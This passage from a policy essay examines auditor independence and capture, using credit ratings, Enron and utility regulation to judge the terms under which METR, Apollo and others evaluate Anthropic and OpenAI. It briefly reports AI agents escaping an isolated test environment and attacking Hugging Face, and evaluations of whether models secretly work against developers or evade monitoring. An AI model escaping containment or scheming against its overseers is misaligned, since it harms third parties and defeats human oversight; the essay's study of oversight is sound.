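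That paper is an argument from psychology, but later experiments support it. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) asked people to value a company on behalf of either its buyer or its seller. Their estimates favoured the side they represented, even when they gave them privately and were paid to be accurate. Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) found a similar bias in forensic psychologists and psychiatrists. The researchers had them assess the same offenders' files, leading some to believe that the prosecution had hired them and others that the defence had. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to rate the offenders as more dangerous.

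Charging investors instead of issuers wouldn't remove this bias. In the experiment in *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018), participants' ratings leaned towards the paying investor's position. The bias was smaller when the rated company had more sophisticated investors, who could be expected to examine the rating closely.

Much of the misreporting in Gujarat was deliberate, such as auditors recording readings for samples they never took. The experiment shows that changing auditors' incentives can make them much more honest, but it also broke the link between auditor and client, so it may have reduced both deliberate and unconscious bias.

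AI testing leaves a lot of room for unconscious bias because testers have to decide how long to keep trying to get a dangerous answer out of a model and whether a borderline score matters. A tester who hopes that a client's model is safe might stop a day early without writing anything false. Courts could in principle hide from an expert which side had hired her, but an AI tester usually knows whose model she is testing.

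### Enron and the reforms of 2002

Enron, an American energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding large debts from its investors. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. Andersen also sold Enron consulting services and had taken over much of its internal auditing, so it was partly checking its own work. When Carl Bass, an accounting expert at Andersen, objected to some of Enron's methods, Enron complained and Andersen stopped him from advising on the account. Andersen staff later shredded documents about Enron. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in 2002, and its clients left. Little of the firm remained by the time the Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005.

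Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The Act stops auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the listed companies they audit, including bookkeeping, the design of financial computer systems and internal auditing. In the formula, this lowers V, because an auditor that loses a client no longer loses a consulting contract too. The Act also made a committee of the company's board, rather than its managers, responsible for hiring the auditor, and required the partner in charge of an audit to hand over to a colleague after some years. Duflo and colleagues note that three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial markets regulator, wanted companies to have to change audit *firms* regularly. Congress didn't require this, and the company still chooses and pays its auditor.

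Researchers disagree about how much harm consulting fees did. Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002) found that companies that bought relatively more consulting from their auditors showed more signs of manipulating their reported profits. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) found no sign that such fees made auditors less willing to warn that a client might fail. Enron may have been an unusually bad case, or the fees may have affected less visible judgements than a public warning.

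The Act's other main reform was the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit body under the SEC that registers the auditors of listed companies, inspects their work and can fine or bar them. Before that, the profession had largely supervised itself. The board's inspections raise q, and its power to fine and bar auditors raises P.

The inspections seem to help. Some foreign governments refused to let the board's inspectors examine auditors in their countries, so Lamoreaux (2016) could compare inspected and uninspected countries' auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States. Auditors whom the board could inspect were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weaknesses in its financial controls. DeFond and Lennox (2017) found that inspections also improved American auditors' checks of their clients' financial controls. Neither study used random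 assignment, and countries that block inspectors may differ in other ways.

An inspection works best if the auditor doesn't know which files the inspectors will open. KPMG, one of the largest accounting firms, hired staff from the PCAOB and through them obtained confidential lists of the audits that the board planned to inspect. Some KPMG partners then had those audits reviewed again before the inspectors arrived. In 2018, prosecutors charged several of the people involved. The prospect of a job at KPMG had helped undermine inspections, the board's main tool. The same could happen to a regulator that inspects AI auditors if its staff leave to work for them.

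The board isn't safe from politics either. Its chair, Erica Williams, left in July 2025 after the SEC's new chairman asked her to resign.

### When does reputation keep auditors honest?

Defenders of the existing system say that an auditor's business depends entirely on its reputation, and some evidence supports them. Becker and Milbourn cite a study of Moody's and S&P from 1997 to 2002, in which Covitz and Harrison found that concern for reputation outweighed any conflict of interest. Duflo and colleagues found signs that more accurate auditors could charge more even in Gujarat. A theoretical paper, *Information Acquisition and Rating Agencies*, argues that reputation can keep ratings sound whoever pays, and blames distorted ratings more on the regulators who relied on them.

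If the law says that a pension fund may buy only highly rated bonds, a high rating is worth paying for even when nobody believes it. Scholl's *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* describes how Fathom's plan would partly shield a certified AI developer from some legal claims. Such a certificate would likewise be valuable to the developer even if no customer trusted the auditor who issued it.

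Reputation seems to be a better check on auditors when people soon find out whether they were right. Competition appears to improve the forecasts of stock analysts, which prove right or wrong within months. Analysts' income also comes indirectly from the investors who use their forecasts. A bond may not mature until ten or twenty years after an agency first rates it. An AI auditor who wrongly calls a model safe may not learn of the mistake for years, and may never learn of it if nobody misuses the model.

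Reputation also works only when profits are large enough to be worth protecting, and Becker and Milbourn conclude that it works best with modest competition. Another study they cite found that ratings of insurance companies became more informative when S&P entered a market that previously had only one agency, so adding a second auditor may help even if adding a tenth would not.

Having more clients also gives an auditor more reason to be honest. In the earlier example, an auditor with four clients faced an expected penalty of $1 million for leniency and an expected loss of $2 million for honesty. With 20 clients of the same size, exposure would cost it $100 million and the expected penalty would be $5 million, so honesty would be more profitable. There are only a few frontier AI companies, so an auditor that specialises in them will have few clients, and losing any one of them will hurt its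 business badly.

Andersen had many clients but still gave in to Enron. The whole firm bore the loss of reputation, while the careers of the partners who handled Enron's account depended on that one client. Scholl adds that the threat of closure is less believable now, because governments have avoided destroying another large accounting firm for fear of leaving too few. He also notes that the accountants of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, were fined just $745,000. If the law required frontier AI companies to have an audit and only three firms could do one, a regulator would find it very hard to close any of those firms.

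Scholl concludes that competing AI auditors would offer the least checking the rules allow, as quickly and cheaply as they could. He thinks random assignment would remove that incentive but would also end the competition that is supposed to produce better tests. Auditors in Gujarat could earn more by being accurate even though no plant had chosen them, which suggests a partial answer. *Public vs Private Bodies*, by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, compares auditing in nine high-risk industries. They expect auditors chosen by the audited company to be lenient so that they are chosen again, and auditors appointed by a public body to do good work for the same reason. They take this from earlier research and did not measure it, but it fits what happened when the plants in Gujarat lost the power to choose their auditors.

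## How independent are the outside evaluators of frontier AI companies?

Frontier AI companies still choose their evaluators, as the plants in Gujarat did before the experiment, but METR, the best known of these evaluators, refuses payment from them. A company can still influence an evaluator it doesn't pay by limiting what the evaluator sees, editing what it publishes, or punishing employees who talk to it.

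### Who pays the evaluators?

METR now also refuses donations from the companies' employees. Its founder, Beth Barnes, once described a looser policy that let employees donate if they weren't senior decision-makers and their gifts made up less than half of METR's funding.

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given METR access to models and free tokens (the units of text by which companies charge for using a model), according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. METR uses the tokens for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations. If a company withdrew them, METR's costs would rise, but METR can now afford to pay more. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. Its first large grant, described in METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), was about $17 million.

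METR's money comes from foundations, wealthy individuals and, to a lesser extent, governments. It lists AISI among its donors and earns a small part of its income from a contract with the EU AI Office. The list doesn't include amounts or whether donors own shares in AI companies. At least two people behind the named donors have invested in Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn, the main funder behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, led the company's first large funding round in 2021, and Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive who co-founded Schmidt Sciences, took part in it. METR promises to disclose in its reports any conflict of interest that it can't remove.

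In September 2026 Kevin Bass, a Substack writer, made the more serious allegation that METR ultimately depends on the Anthropic shares of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, through two philanthropic organisations, Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* repeated the claim without checking it. Moskovitz replied that the shares are entirely in his foundation and bring him no personal benefit, and the head of Coefficient Giving said that his organisation had not received them. METR names neither organisation in its list, but it also thanks "many others".

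If the allegation is true, the sums are large enough to matter. Forbes estimated that Moskovitz and his wife had donated a stake of up to 0.8 per cent in Anthropic, which would be worth more than $7 billion at the company's May 2026 valuation. If a damaging METR report lowered that valuation by 1 per cent (an invented figure), the stake would lose about $77 million in value, slightly more than METR raised in six months. A charity holding that stake would have a reason to hope for good news about Anthropic, but nobody has shown that a donor ever asked METR for a more favourable report.

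Critics also point to personal ties. The Blaze's hostile article *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026) notes that METR grew out of an organisation led by Paul Christiano, a former housemate and colleague of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Barnes used to work at OpenAI and DeepMind, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. Such ties are common in a field this small. A more concrete problem is that assessors who come from AI companies may still own shares that they can't yet sell, as Koivula and Tlaie point out in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (2025).

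Commercial evaluators have more obvious conflicts of interest. In September Anthropic named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. An *embedded evaluator* is an outsider who works inside an AI company with nearly the same access as its staff. Faculty presumably charges for its work, though Reuters did not mention a fee. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators "are only useful if people can trust what they report".

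Accenture's other business with Anthropic may matter more than the fee. In December 2025 the two companies announced a joint business group to bring Anthropic's Claude models to large organisations, and said they would train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use them. A harsh report from Faculty could hurt a product that Accenture, its parent company, helps to sell. American auditor independence rules generally forbid an accounting firm from having this kind of joint business with a company it audits.

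Goodfire, which studies what happens inside AI models, is another commercial evaluator with a financial interest beyond its fee. OpenAI hired it in November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. An evaluator that might later sell itself to its client has a reason to stay on good terms with it. Goodfire also has a link to OpenAI's main rival, Anthropic, which invested in it in 2025.

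METR's finances are clearly more independent of the companies than Faculty's or Goodfire's. But few evaluators could copy METR's funding model, because there may not be enough donors willing to support a whole profession. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that evaluators need "a viable business model" (*AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026).

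### The promises of September 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source models. The attack increased public pressure for outside checks. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei called for slower development of advanced models and promised to bring embedded evaluators into Anthropic. The evaluators would have "employee-like access" to verify safety practices and report incidents, and could publish their key findings "without editorial control".

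OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same kind of access that day. A few days later OpenAI added that assessors should have "editorial independence". Neither phrase has a settled meaning. An employee can read internal messages and ask colleagues what went wrong, but she signs a confidentiality agreement and can't publish what she learns. An evaluator with the same access would need much more freedom to publish to be of any use to the public.

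On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now SpaceXAI) signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It sets out four layers of protection, including the company's own monitoring of what its systems can do and whether they follow human intentions, a committee of the board, and work with an outside auditor or evaluator. The Accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". It doesn't specify how the outside reviews should work, as Reuters noted, so a company could meet that commitment by hiring a consultant for a week.

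The evaluators had set out their minimum conditions in a public letter that month. More than 200 researchers signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, who did much of the early work behind modern AI. They asked for control over their findings, broad access to the companies, and protection from retaliation.

### The argument over editorial control

In October Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish. The two people said that both companies still wanted strict editorial control as of 5 October, more than three weeks after Amodei's essay. One person said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October.

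Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said the account did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said it had made clear, in current talks with evaluators it had worked with before, that they controlled their methods, conclusions and publications. But it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators while those evaluators learned how its models work. OpenAI said it wasn't asking to approve whole reports, and that it normally removes confidential information and lets evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions.

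A contract that Reuters saw is consistent with parts of both accounts. It can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Technology companies routinely include such clauses in their contracts, and this one would leave an evaluator free to criticise. But its effect depends largely on what the company can call confidential. Anthropic, for example, regards information about its computing power and training as commercially sensitive. An evaluator might need that kind of information to support a warning that a company was about to build a much more capable model.

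The companies also feared that embedded staff would take secrets to a rival. This fear is reasonable because an evaluator may work at several companies in the same year. In February 2026, METR explained that it sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and restricts the most sensitive information to small groups. Even so, it had two security incidents that year. Attackers stole a key that gave access to publicly available models, and later probed METR's systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

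Reuters' source described two precautions the companies were discussing. One was to have company employees watch the embedded teams work. That would make leaks harder, but staff would probably speak less frankly with a colleague listening. The other was to stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. A small organisation might then depend on a single company for nearly all its work, and the evidence from credit ratings suggests that this would give it more to lose by being honest. METR has since reached agreements with both companies, so evidently neither banned the whole organisation from working with the other.

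### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

Anthropic announced its terms for outside evaluators on 15 October. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers. First-tier evaluators carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Second-tier evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval, but Anthropic can redact some details. The third tier adds access similar to an employee's, and METR is the only evaluator in it so far.

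Anthropic gave six METR employees laptops, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic also encourages its staff to talk to the METR employees as they would to colleagues working on the same risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators stationing examiners inside large banks.

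Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's reports but can require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. This should discourage excessive redaction, because readers would learn that METR objected, even if they couldn't judge the dispute.

The first tier is much weaker. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado para auditar sus propios* (2026) reports four conditions that Anthropic thinks an evaluator of frontier models should meet: expertise, independence from the company, enough access, and freedom to publish without prior restrictions. SecureBio, which reviews the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, can't meet the last condition because Anthropic must approve what SecureBio publishes. Anthropic may give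 it more freedom after this review. Until that happens, a favourable report from SecureBio should carry less weight than one from METR, however good SecureBio's biologists are.

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Six Apollo employees will spend four months inside the company, checking whether its models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, and can set its own priorities within that run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish some of its findings. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot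 like contract work.

The table compares the terms. A dash means that the news coverage of the agreements doesn't give the detail.

| Evaluator | Staff | Duration | Access | Who may redact | Can the evaluator dispute redactions in public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio at Anthropic (first tier) | — | — | Narrow review of one chapter of a risk report | Anthropic, which must approve publication | — |
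| Second tier at Anthropic | — | — | More information than the first tier | Anthropic | Yes |
| METR at Anthropic (third tier) | 6 | — | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Anthropic, in narrow categories | Yes |
| Apollo at OpenAI | 6 | 4 months | Selected models, training data, records and approved staff | OpenAI, but not because a finding is unfavourable | It can explain how they affect its conclusions |
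| METR at OpenAI | — | — | Models and records from one large training run | OpenAI | It can disclose major redactions, by OpenAI's stated practice |
| Transluce at OpenAI | — | — | OpenAI's own alignment tests | OpenAI | As for METR at OpenAI |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | — | — | Model internals during training | OpenAI | As for METR at OpenAI |

Apollo's terms are the most detailed of OpenAI's four. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold data for technical, security or commercial reasons, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it looks bad. Apollo may speak only to employees OpenAI approves, though it can suggest others. If someone else at OpenAI approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve the company before any substantive conversation.

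Another rule limits how Apollo can use what it hears. Suppose an approved engineer mentions that her team skipped a safety test. Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo finds separate evidence. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule keeps unverified gossip about OpenAI from being published. But it also shows OpenAI what its employees have told Apollo before anything is published, and employees who foresee this may keep quiet.

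Critics quickly compared these terms with Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's staff messages on Slack. She said only two of them seem to be allowed to talk to employees, which matters because employees "tell you what you're missing" (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

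OpenAI linked the agreements to the White House Accord, and Mowshowitz thinks they plausibly satisfy it. He is right that they fall short of Altman's pledge, because Apollo, unlike an employee, can't talk to colleagues without asking the company first. METR's terms at Anthropic come much closer to what the two chief executives promised in September.

### The terms of earlier reviews

METR and Redwood Research reviewed the Hugging Face attack before either company had made these promises. METR, as usual, took no payment from OpenAI. The researchers had planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but the work took six days over three visits. They noticed gaps in the records of the agents' actions, and OpenAI supplied a more complete set only on the last visit, so a report written after the planned two days would have relied on incomplete evidence.

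OpenAI then redacted nonpublic information from the report. METR and Redwood also changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They told readers about these changes, stood by their findings, and said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed.

More troublingly, the evaluators also said they worried that a harsh experience might deter companies from inviting outside evaluators after future incidents, and that this affected their judgement calls while writing, editing and redacting the report. METR had already acknowledged that it has a reason to stay on cordial terms with companies. This doesn't mean the evaluators hid anything. They may even have been right to think that the public is better off with a slightly gentler report and a second invitation, but readers can't tell how much gentler the report was as a result.

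METR and Redwood had less freedom in another review at OpenAI, from 21 July to 11 August. Each sent one researcher to test the company's system for monitoring its own AI agents. The researchers worked on site, accompanied by staff, and used OpenAI computers that never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary that OpenAI could redact. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the evaluators couldn't independently disclose those redactions. The terms signed in October and November are an improvement.

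In another exercise in early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test some of their internal models for a joint report on the risk that AI agents will deliberately cause harm inside a company. METR first wrote a private report for each company, which could then approve the use of nonpublic evidence, according to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. A company that withholds approval can't change METR's opinion, but it can limit the evidence METR may use to support it.

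METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are better evidence of independence in practice. In March 2026 METR received an unredacted copy of one report and publicly assessed Anthropic's redactions against four criteria. In May it reviewed a section on the risks of using AI to automate AI research and found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion, criticising Anthropic's reasoning and its interpretation of a survey. Five months later Anthropic gave METR more access than it gave any other evaluator.

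At least one company, Anthropic, has tolerated published criticism from an evaluator, METR. This criticism was fairly easy to tolerate, because a weak argument in a technical report is much less embarrassing than evidence that managers ignored a warning. Anthropic also gains from working with a respected critic. If it had dropped METR in the summer, journalists would have asked why, and it would have had trouble finding a replacement with a similar reputation, but a lesser-known evaluator couldn't count on that protection.

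### The dismissals at OpenAI

A company that wants to keep information from its evaluators may find it easier to pressure its own staff than to pressure the evaluators. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety. A spokesperson said they had violated its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed OpenAI had dismissed them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for the two organisations that investigated the Hugging Face attack.

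Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. OpenAI disputed this. It said it was committed to embedded assessors and was finalising contracts with them, and it announced four agreements the following month. Korbak was not satisfied, and called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly.

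Both versions could be accurate. An employee who sends an evaluator a document without permission both breaks a confidentiality rule and communicates with the evaluator in a way the company dislikes. To judge whether the dismissals were fair, an outsider would need to know what the three employees shared, whether OpenAI had authorised it, and how the company treats similar breaches that don't involve evaluators, but none of this is public.

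Whoever is right, an employee who knows about a safety problem and has watched three colleagues lose their jobs will probably hesitate to mention it to an outsider. With OpenAI's list of approved contacts, staff at least know which conversations are safe. But OpenAI draws up the list, and the person who knows about the problem may not be on it.

California's 2025 law on frontier AI protects certain employees who report catastrophic dangers to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities or to people inside the company with authority to deal with them. It doesn't protect employees for reporting to a private evaluator. The evaluators' letter asked for protection from retaliation. METR proposed in October that companies allow private interviews with their staff, which would be safe only if the company couldn't punish people for what they said.

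### Who chooses the evaluators?

Anthropic and OpenAI decide who evaluates them, and experts told Reuters that this undermines the evaluators' independence. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence and was a science envoy for the Biden administration, said that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone tells them so.

A company can also influence a review by choosing what the evaluator examines. Apollo will assess four claims about OpenAI's models, and METR will examine one of the company's training runs. These are sensible places to start, but OpenAI agreed to each subject in advance. If its worst problem is in another training run, both evaluators could do excellent work and miss it. METR has more freedom at Anthropic, where it can publish its own assessments of the company's risks, incidents and practices.

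The companies' defenders reply that this access is voluntary and goes further than anything the law requires. Mowshowitz criticizes OpenAI's terms but still thinks people should welcome them, because nobody was forcing the company to let the evaluators in. He may slightly understate the pressure on OpenAI, which California had just sued over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. But the lawsuit didn't require OpenAI to admit Apollo, and no American law entitles a private evaluator to work inside an AI company.

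The comparison is closer in Europe, because the EU AI Office can compel a company to cooperate, which METR can't do. The EU's code of practice also calls for independent assessments in some circumstances, though signing it is voluntary. The power to compel cooperation is useful when a company is hiding something specific. But METR's six researchers at Anthropic can notice things that no official would have thought to ask for, because they work alongside the people who know about them.

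If legislators tried to replace these voluntary arrangements with a legal right of access, evaluators might therefore end up with less access than METR has now, at least at first. But a legal right would also cover companies that don't want evaluators. The White House Accord doesn't oblige Google, Meta, Nvidia or xAI to match Anthropic's terms, and a developer that is careless about safety has the strongest reason to offer as little access as possible. Anthropic could also decline to renew METR's access after a damaging report, and no law would require it to explain why.

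## Does close engagement with companies and the public work better than distance?

Supporters of engagement want regulators to have some of the closeness that METR's researchers now have at Anthropic. Even an incorruptible official may get the answer wrong if she keeps her distance from everyone, because she misses what companies and the public know. A company knows its product better than any outsider, and will probably admit more to a regulator who doesn't fine it for every admission. It can also warn officials that a rule will backfire before they adopt it. Members of the public know their own priorities. For example, an engineer can estimate how often a water main will burst, but only customers can say what they would pay to prevent it.

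Reiss (2012) complains that scholars too often dismiss such closeness as capture. She wants evidence on when it serves the public and when it doesn't.

### A game with three players

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite made the best-known argument for engagement in their 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*. They built on work by the political scientist John Scholz, who described regulation as a repeated game between a company and a regulator. Each year the company either complies with the purpose of the law or evades it. The regulator either cooperates, by helping to fix problems and forgiving technical breaches, or enforces every rule strictly. The payoffs in this table are invented, and the last row adds a corrupt deal.

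| Company | Regulator | Company gets | Regulator gets | Public gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complies | Cooperates | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Complies | Enforces to the letter | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| Evades | Enforces to the letter | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Evades | Cooperates | 8 | 0 | −10 |
| Evades, and gives the regulator favours worth 4 | Looks away | 4 | 4 | −10 |

If a company and its regulator met only once, the company would do better by evading and the regulator by enforcing to the letter, whatever the other did, and each would get a payoff of 1. But if they deal with each other for ten years, and the regulator cooperates until the company cheats and is strict from then on, a company that always complies gets 30. One that cheats in the first year gets 8 that year and 1 in each later year, or 17 in total. Cooperation can therefore last without goodwill, as long as neither side expects the relationship to end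 soon.

The long relationship that lets a regulator and a company cooperate honestly also gives them time to arrange a corrupt deal, which benefits both more than honest cooperation. Rotating staff and limiting officials' discretion are common precautions against capture, but Ayres and Braithwaite's article *Tripartism* points out that they also make honest cooperation harder, since a regulator who moves on every year can't build trust with companies.

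They propose adding a public-interest group as a third player. The group would see everything the regulator sees, have a seat in the negotiations and have the same right as the regulator to sue the company. Suppose the group would expose a corrupt deal half the time, and exposure would leave the company and the regulator with 1 each. Each would then expect 2.5 from the deal and prefer the 3 from honest cooperation. With these numbers, both do better by cooperating honestly whenever the chance of exposure is above one in three.

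Braithwaite writes on his website that without a third party, regulation "will be captured and corrupted by money power". He also wants the regulator to have an "enforcement pyramid", with cheap, gentle measures such as persuasion at the bottom and harsher ones above. The regulator starts at the bottom and moves up if the company doesn't respond. Persuasion works better when the company knows that it could be fined or lose its licence.

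The public-interest group might also sue a company that complies, to impress its donors, and push everyone back to rigid enforcement. Or the company might buy the group off, which is why Ayres and Braithwaite want other groups to be able to compete for its seat. *Self‐interest and responsive regulation* objects that Ayres and Braithwaite still underrate how subtly interest groups exert influence, and doubts that their reforms would serve the public better. A campaigner who has negotiated with the same executives for ten years may well start to think like them, as bank regulators did in Kwak's account.

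The sociologist Peter Evans reached a related conclusion in *Embedded Autonomy* (1995), which compared how the governments of South Korea, Brazil and India promoted industry, mainly computing. He argued that officials did best when they had close ties to companies and also belonged to a strong civil service, with recruitment on merit, long careers and loyalty to colleagues. Officials who had the ties but not the strong civil service ended up serving the companies, while those in the reverse position lacked information, and companies didn't carry out their plans. Evans called the combination *embedded autonomy* and thought South Korea had come closest to it.

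The comparison with AI is loose, because Evans's officials wanted companies to grow, whereas a safety regulator must sometimes stop them. But it suggests that how many staff an institute has, and how secure their jobs are, matter as much as how often they meet the companies. By that measure, AISI is closer to Evans's ideal than its American counterpart, which is smaller and less settled.

### Customers at the negotiating table

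Florida has had something like Ayres and Braithwaite's third player since 1974, when the legislature created an Office of Public Counsel to represent customers in utility cases. The Public Service Commission sets prices, and the Public Counsel can read its files, demand evidence from companies, and challenge the commission's decisions. Cases normally go to a trial-like hearing, but the Public Counsel and the company can sign a settlement instead, and the commission has almost always adopted it.

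*Stipulations, the Consumer Advocate and Utility Regulation in Florida* (Littlechild, 2006) examines 93 reviews from 1976 to 2002 of whether a telephone, electricity or gas company was earning too much.

| How the review ended | Reviews | Average cut in the company's revenue | Share of all cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settlement signed by the Public Counsel | 29 | $49.6 million | 77% |
| No such settlement | 64 | $6.7 million | 23% |

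The office achieved this with about 15 staff and a tenth of the commission's budget. It also had little formal independence, since the Public Counsel needs reappointment every year, though Jack Shreve kept the job for more than 25 years.

The table exaggerates what the settlements achieved. A lawyer representing customers wants credit for a big price cut, so he has more reason to negotiate when one is likely anyway. Littlechild acknowledges that his figures don't show that settlements caused the cuts, although he believes the cuts would have been smaller or later without the settlements. When companies asked for higher prices, the Public Counsel signed only six settlements in 82 cases. Those typically gave the company about a third of what it wanted, compared with about half after a hearing, but six cases are too few to show much.

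The parties negotiated to get different results from those a hearing would have given them, not to save legal costs. Those costs were orders of magnitude smaller than the revenues at stake, according to a summary of Littlechild's later work on Florida's electricity companies published by EPRG, a Cambridge research group. The drawback is that the parties negotiate in private, so the public can't see what each side gave up.

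Florida's utilities can also settle without the Public Counsel. In 2012 Florida Power & Light (FPL), the state's largest electricity company, asked for higher prices and reached a settlement that the Public Counsel opposed. The commission approved it, and the state's supreme court upheld the decision in *Citizens of the State of Florida, etc. v. Florida Public Service Commission*. In August 2025 FPL signed a deal with ten groups that cut its request by about 30 per cent (WGCU, *FPL rate settlement cuts request by nearly a third*, 2025). The Public Counsel called the remaining increase "unconscionable" (*State Office Of Public Counsel Vows To Fight ‘Unconscionable’ FPL Rate Increase*, 2025). He and several consumer and energy justice groups then filed a rival deal that would have cut the request by nearly half, but FPL rejected it (Ritchie, *Public counsel, groups opposing Florida rate hike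 settlement file their own deal*, 2025). The commission approved FPL's deal that November.

A year earlier, another company, Duke Energy Florida, had settled with the Public Counsel himself. *Duke Energy Florida settlement slashes rate hike request* (Ritchie, 2024) reports that the company accepted $727 million over three years after asking for $2.1 billion. The comparison is limited because a company can ask for more than it expects to get. But a company that may choose which customers to settle with will probably choose the ones who are cheapest to satisfy. Including a third player in negotiations is therefore much less useful if the company can choose a different one.

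Littlechild and Joseph Doucet found that settlements also became common in Canada, where pipeline companies negotiate their charges with the oil and gas companies that use the pipelines. Those customers have their own lawyers and engineers. Scotland tried to organise households, which have neither.

In 2011 the Water Industry Commission for Scotland, the Scottish water regulator, had to decide which service improvements were worth paying for, and felt badly placed to judge. It joined with Scottish Water, the publicly owned supplier, and a consumer body to create a nine-member Customer Forum, which would research what customers wanted and try to agree a business plan with the company. *The Customer Forum* (Littlechild, 2014) describes how the founders tried to protect the Forum's independence. Scottish Water helped to choose the chair but had no active role in choosing the other members. Even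 so, one of them was finance director of a water retailer that Scottish Water owned.

In January 2014 the Forum and Scottish Water agreed a plan for 2015 to 2021, and two months later the regulator proposed charges consistent with it. If they hadn't agreed, each could have told the regulator why, and the regulator would have set the charges itself. Forum members thought having to explain a failure to agree put strong pressure on the company.

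Littlechild calls the Forum one of the most successful innovations in British utility regulation. He had advised the regulator on setting it up, and the regulator paid for his study. Water charges had also been falling in real terms since 2006, so one can't credit the Forum with low prices.

A second Forum negotiated the plan for 2021 to 2027, according to Scottish Water. The Forum had limited room to bargain over price because WICS had already concluded that charges must rise by 1 to 2 per cent a year above inflation. Scottish Business News reports that Scottish households now have the second-lowest average water bills in the UK and that Scottish Water's service score is its highest ever. But investment is on course to be about £400 million less than planned, partly because charges brought in less than expected. Current customers benefit from low bills, but many of the people who will depend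 on the pipes in 2050 can't take part in the negotiations.

The Scottish bodies agreed in 2024 to involve customers throughout the next review, as Water Magazine's *Landmark agreement in Scotland to put consumers at heart of future water* (2024) describes. They work together but still disagree about charges. Scottish Water wants charges to rise by 3.3 per cent more than inflation, while Consumer Scotland, the public body that now represents consumers, supports the regulator's proposed limit of 2 per cent.

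### Do negotiated rules save time or lawsuits?

American agencies have tried *negotiated rulemaking*, in which companies, campaigners and agency officials meet to agree on a draft rule before the agency asks for public comments. Supporters promised faster rules and fewer lawsuits. They often said that opponents took 80 per cent of the Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) rules to court.

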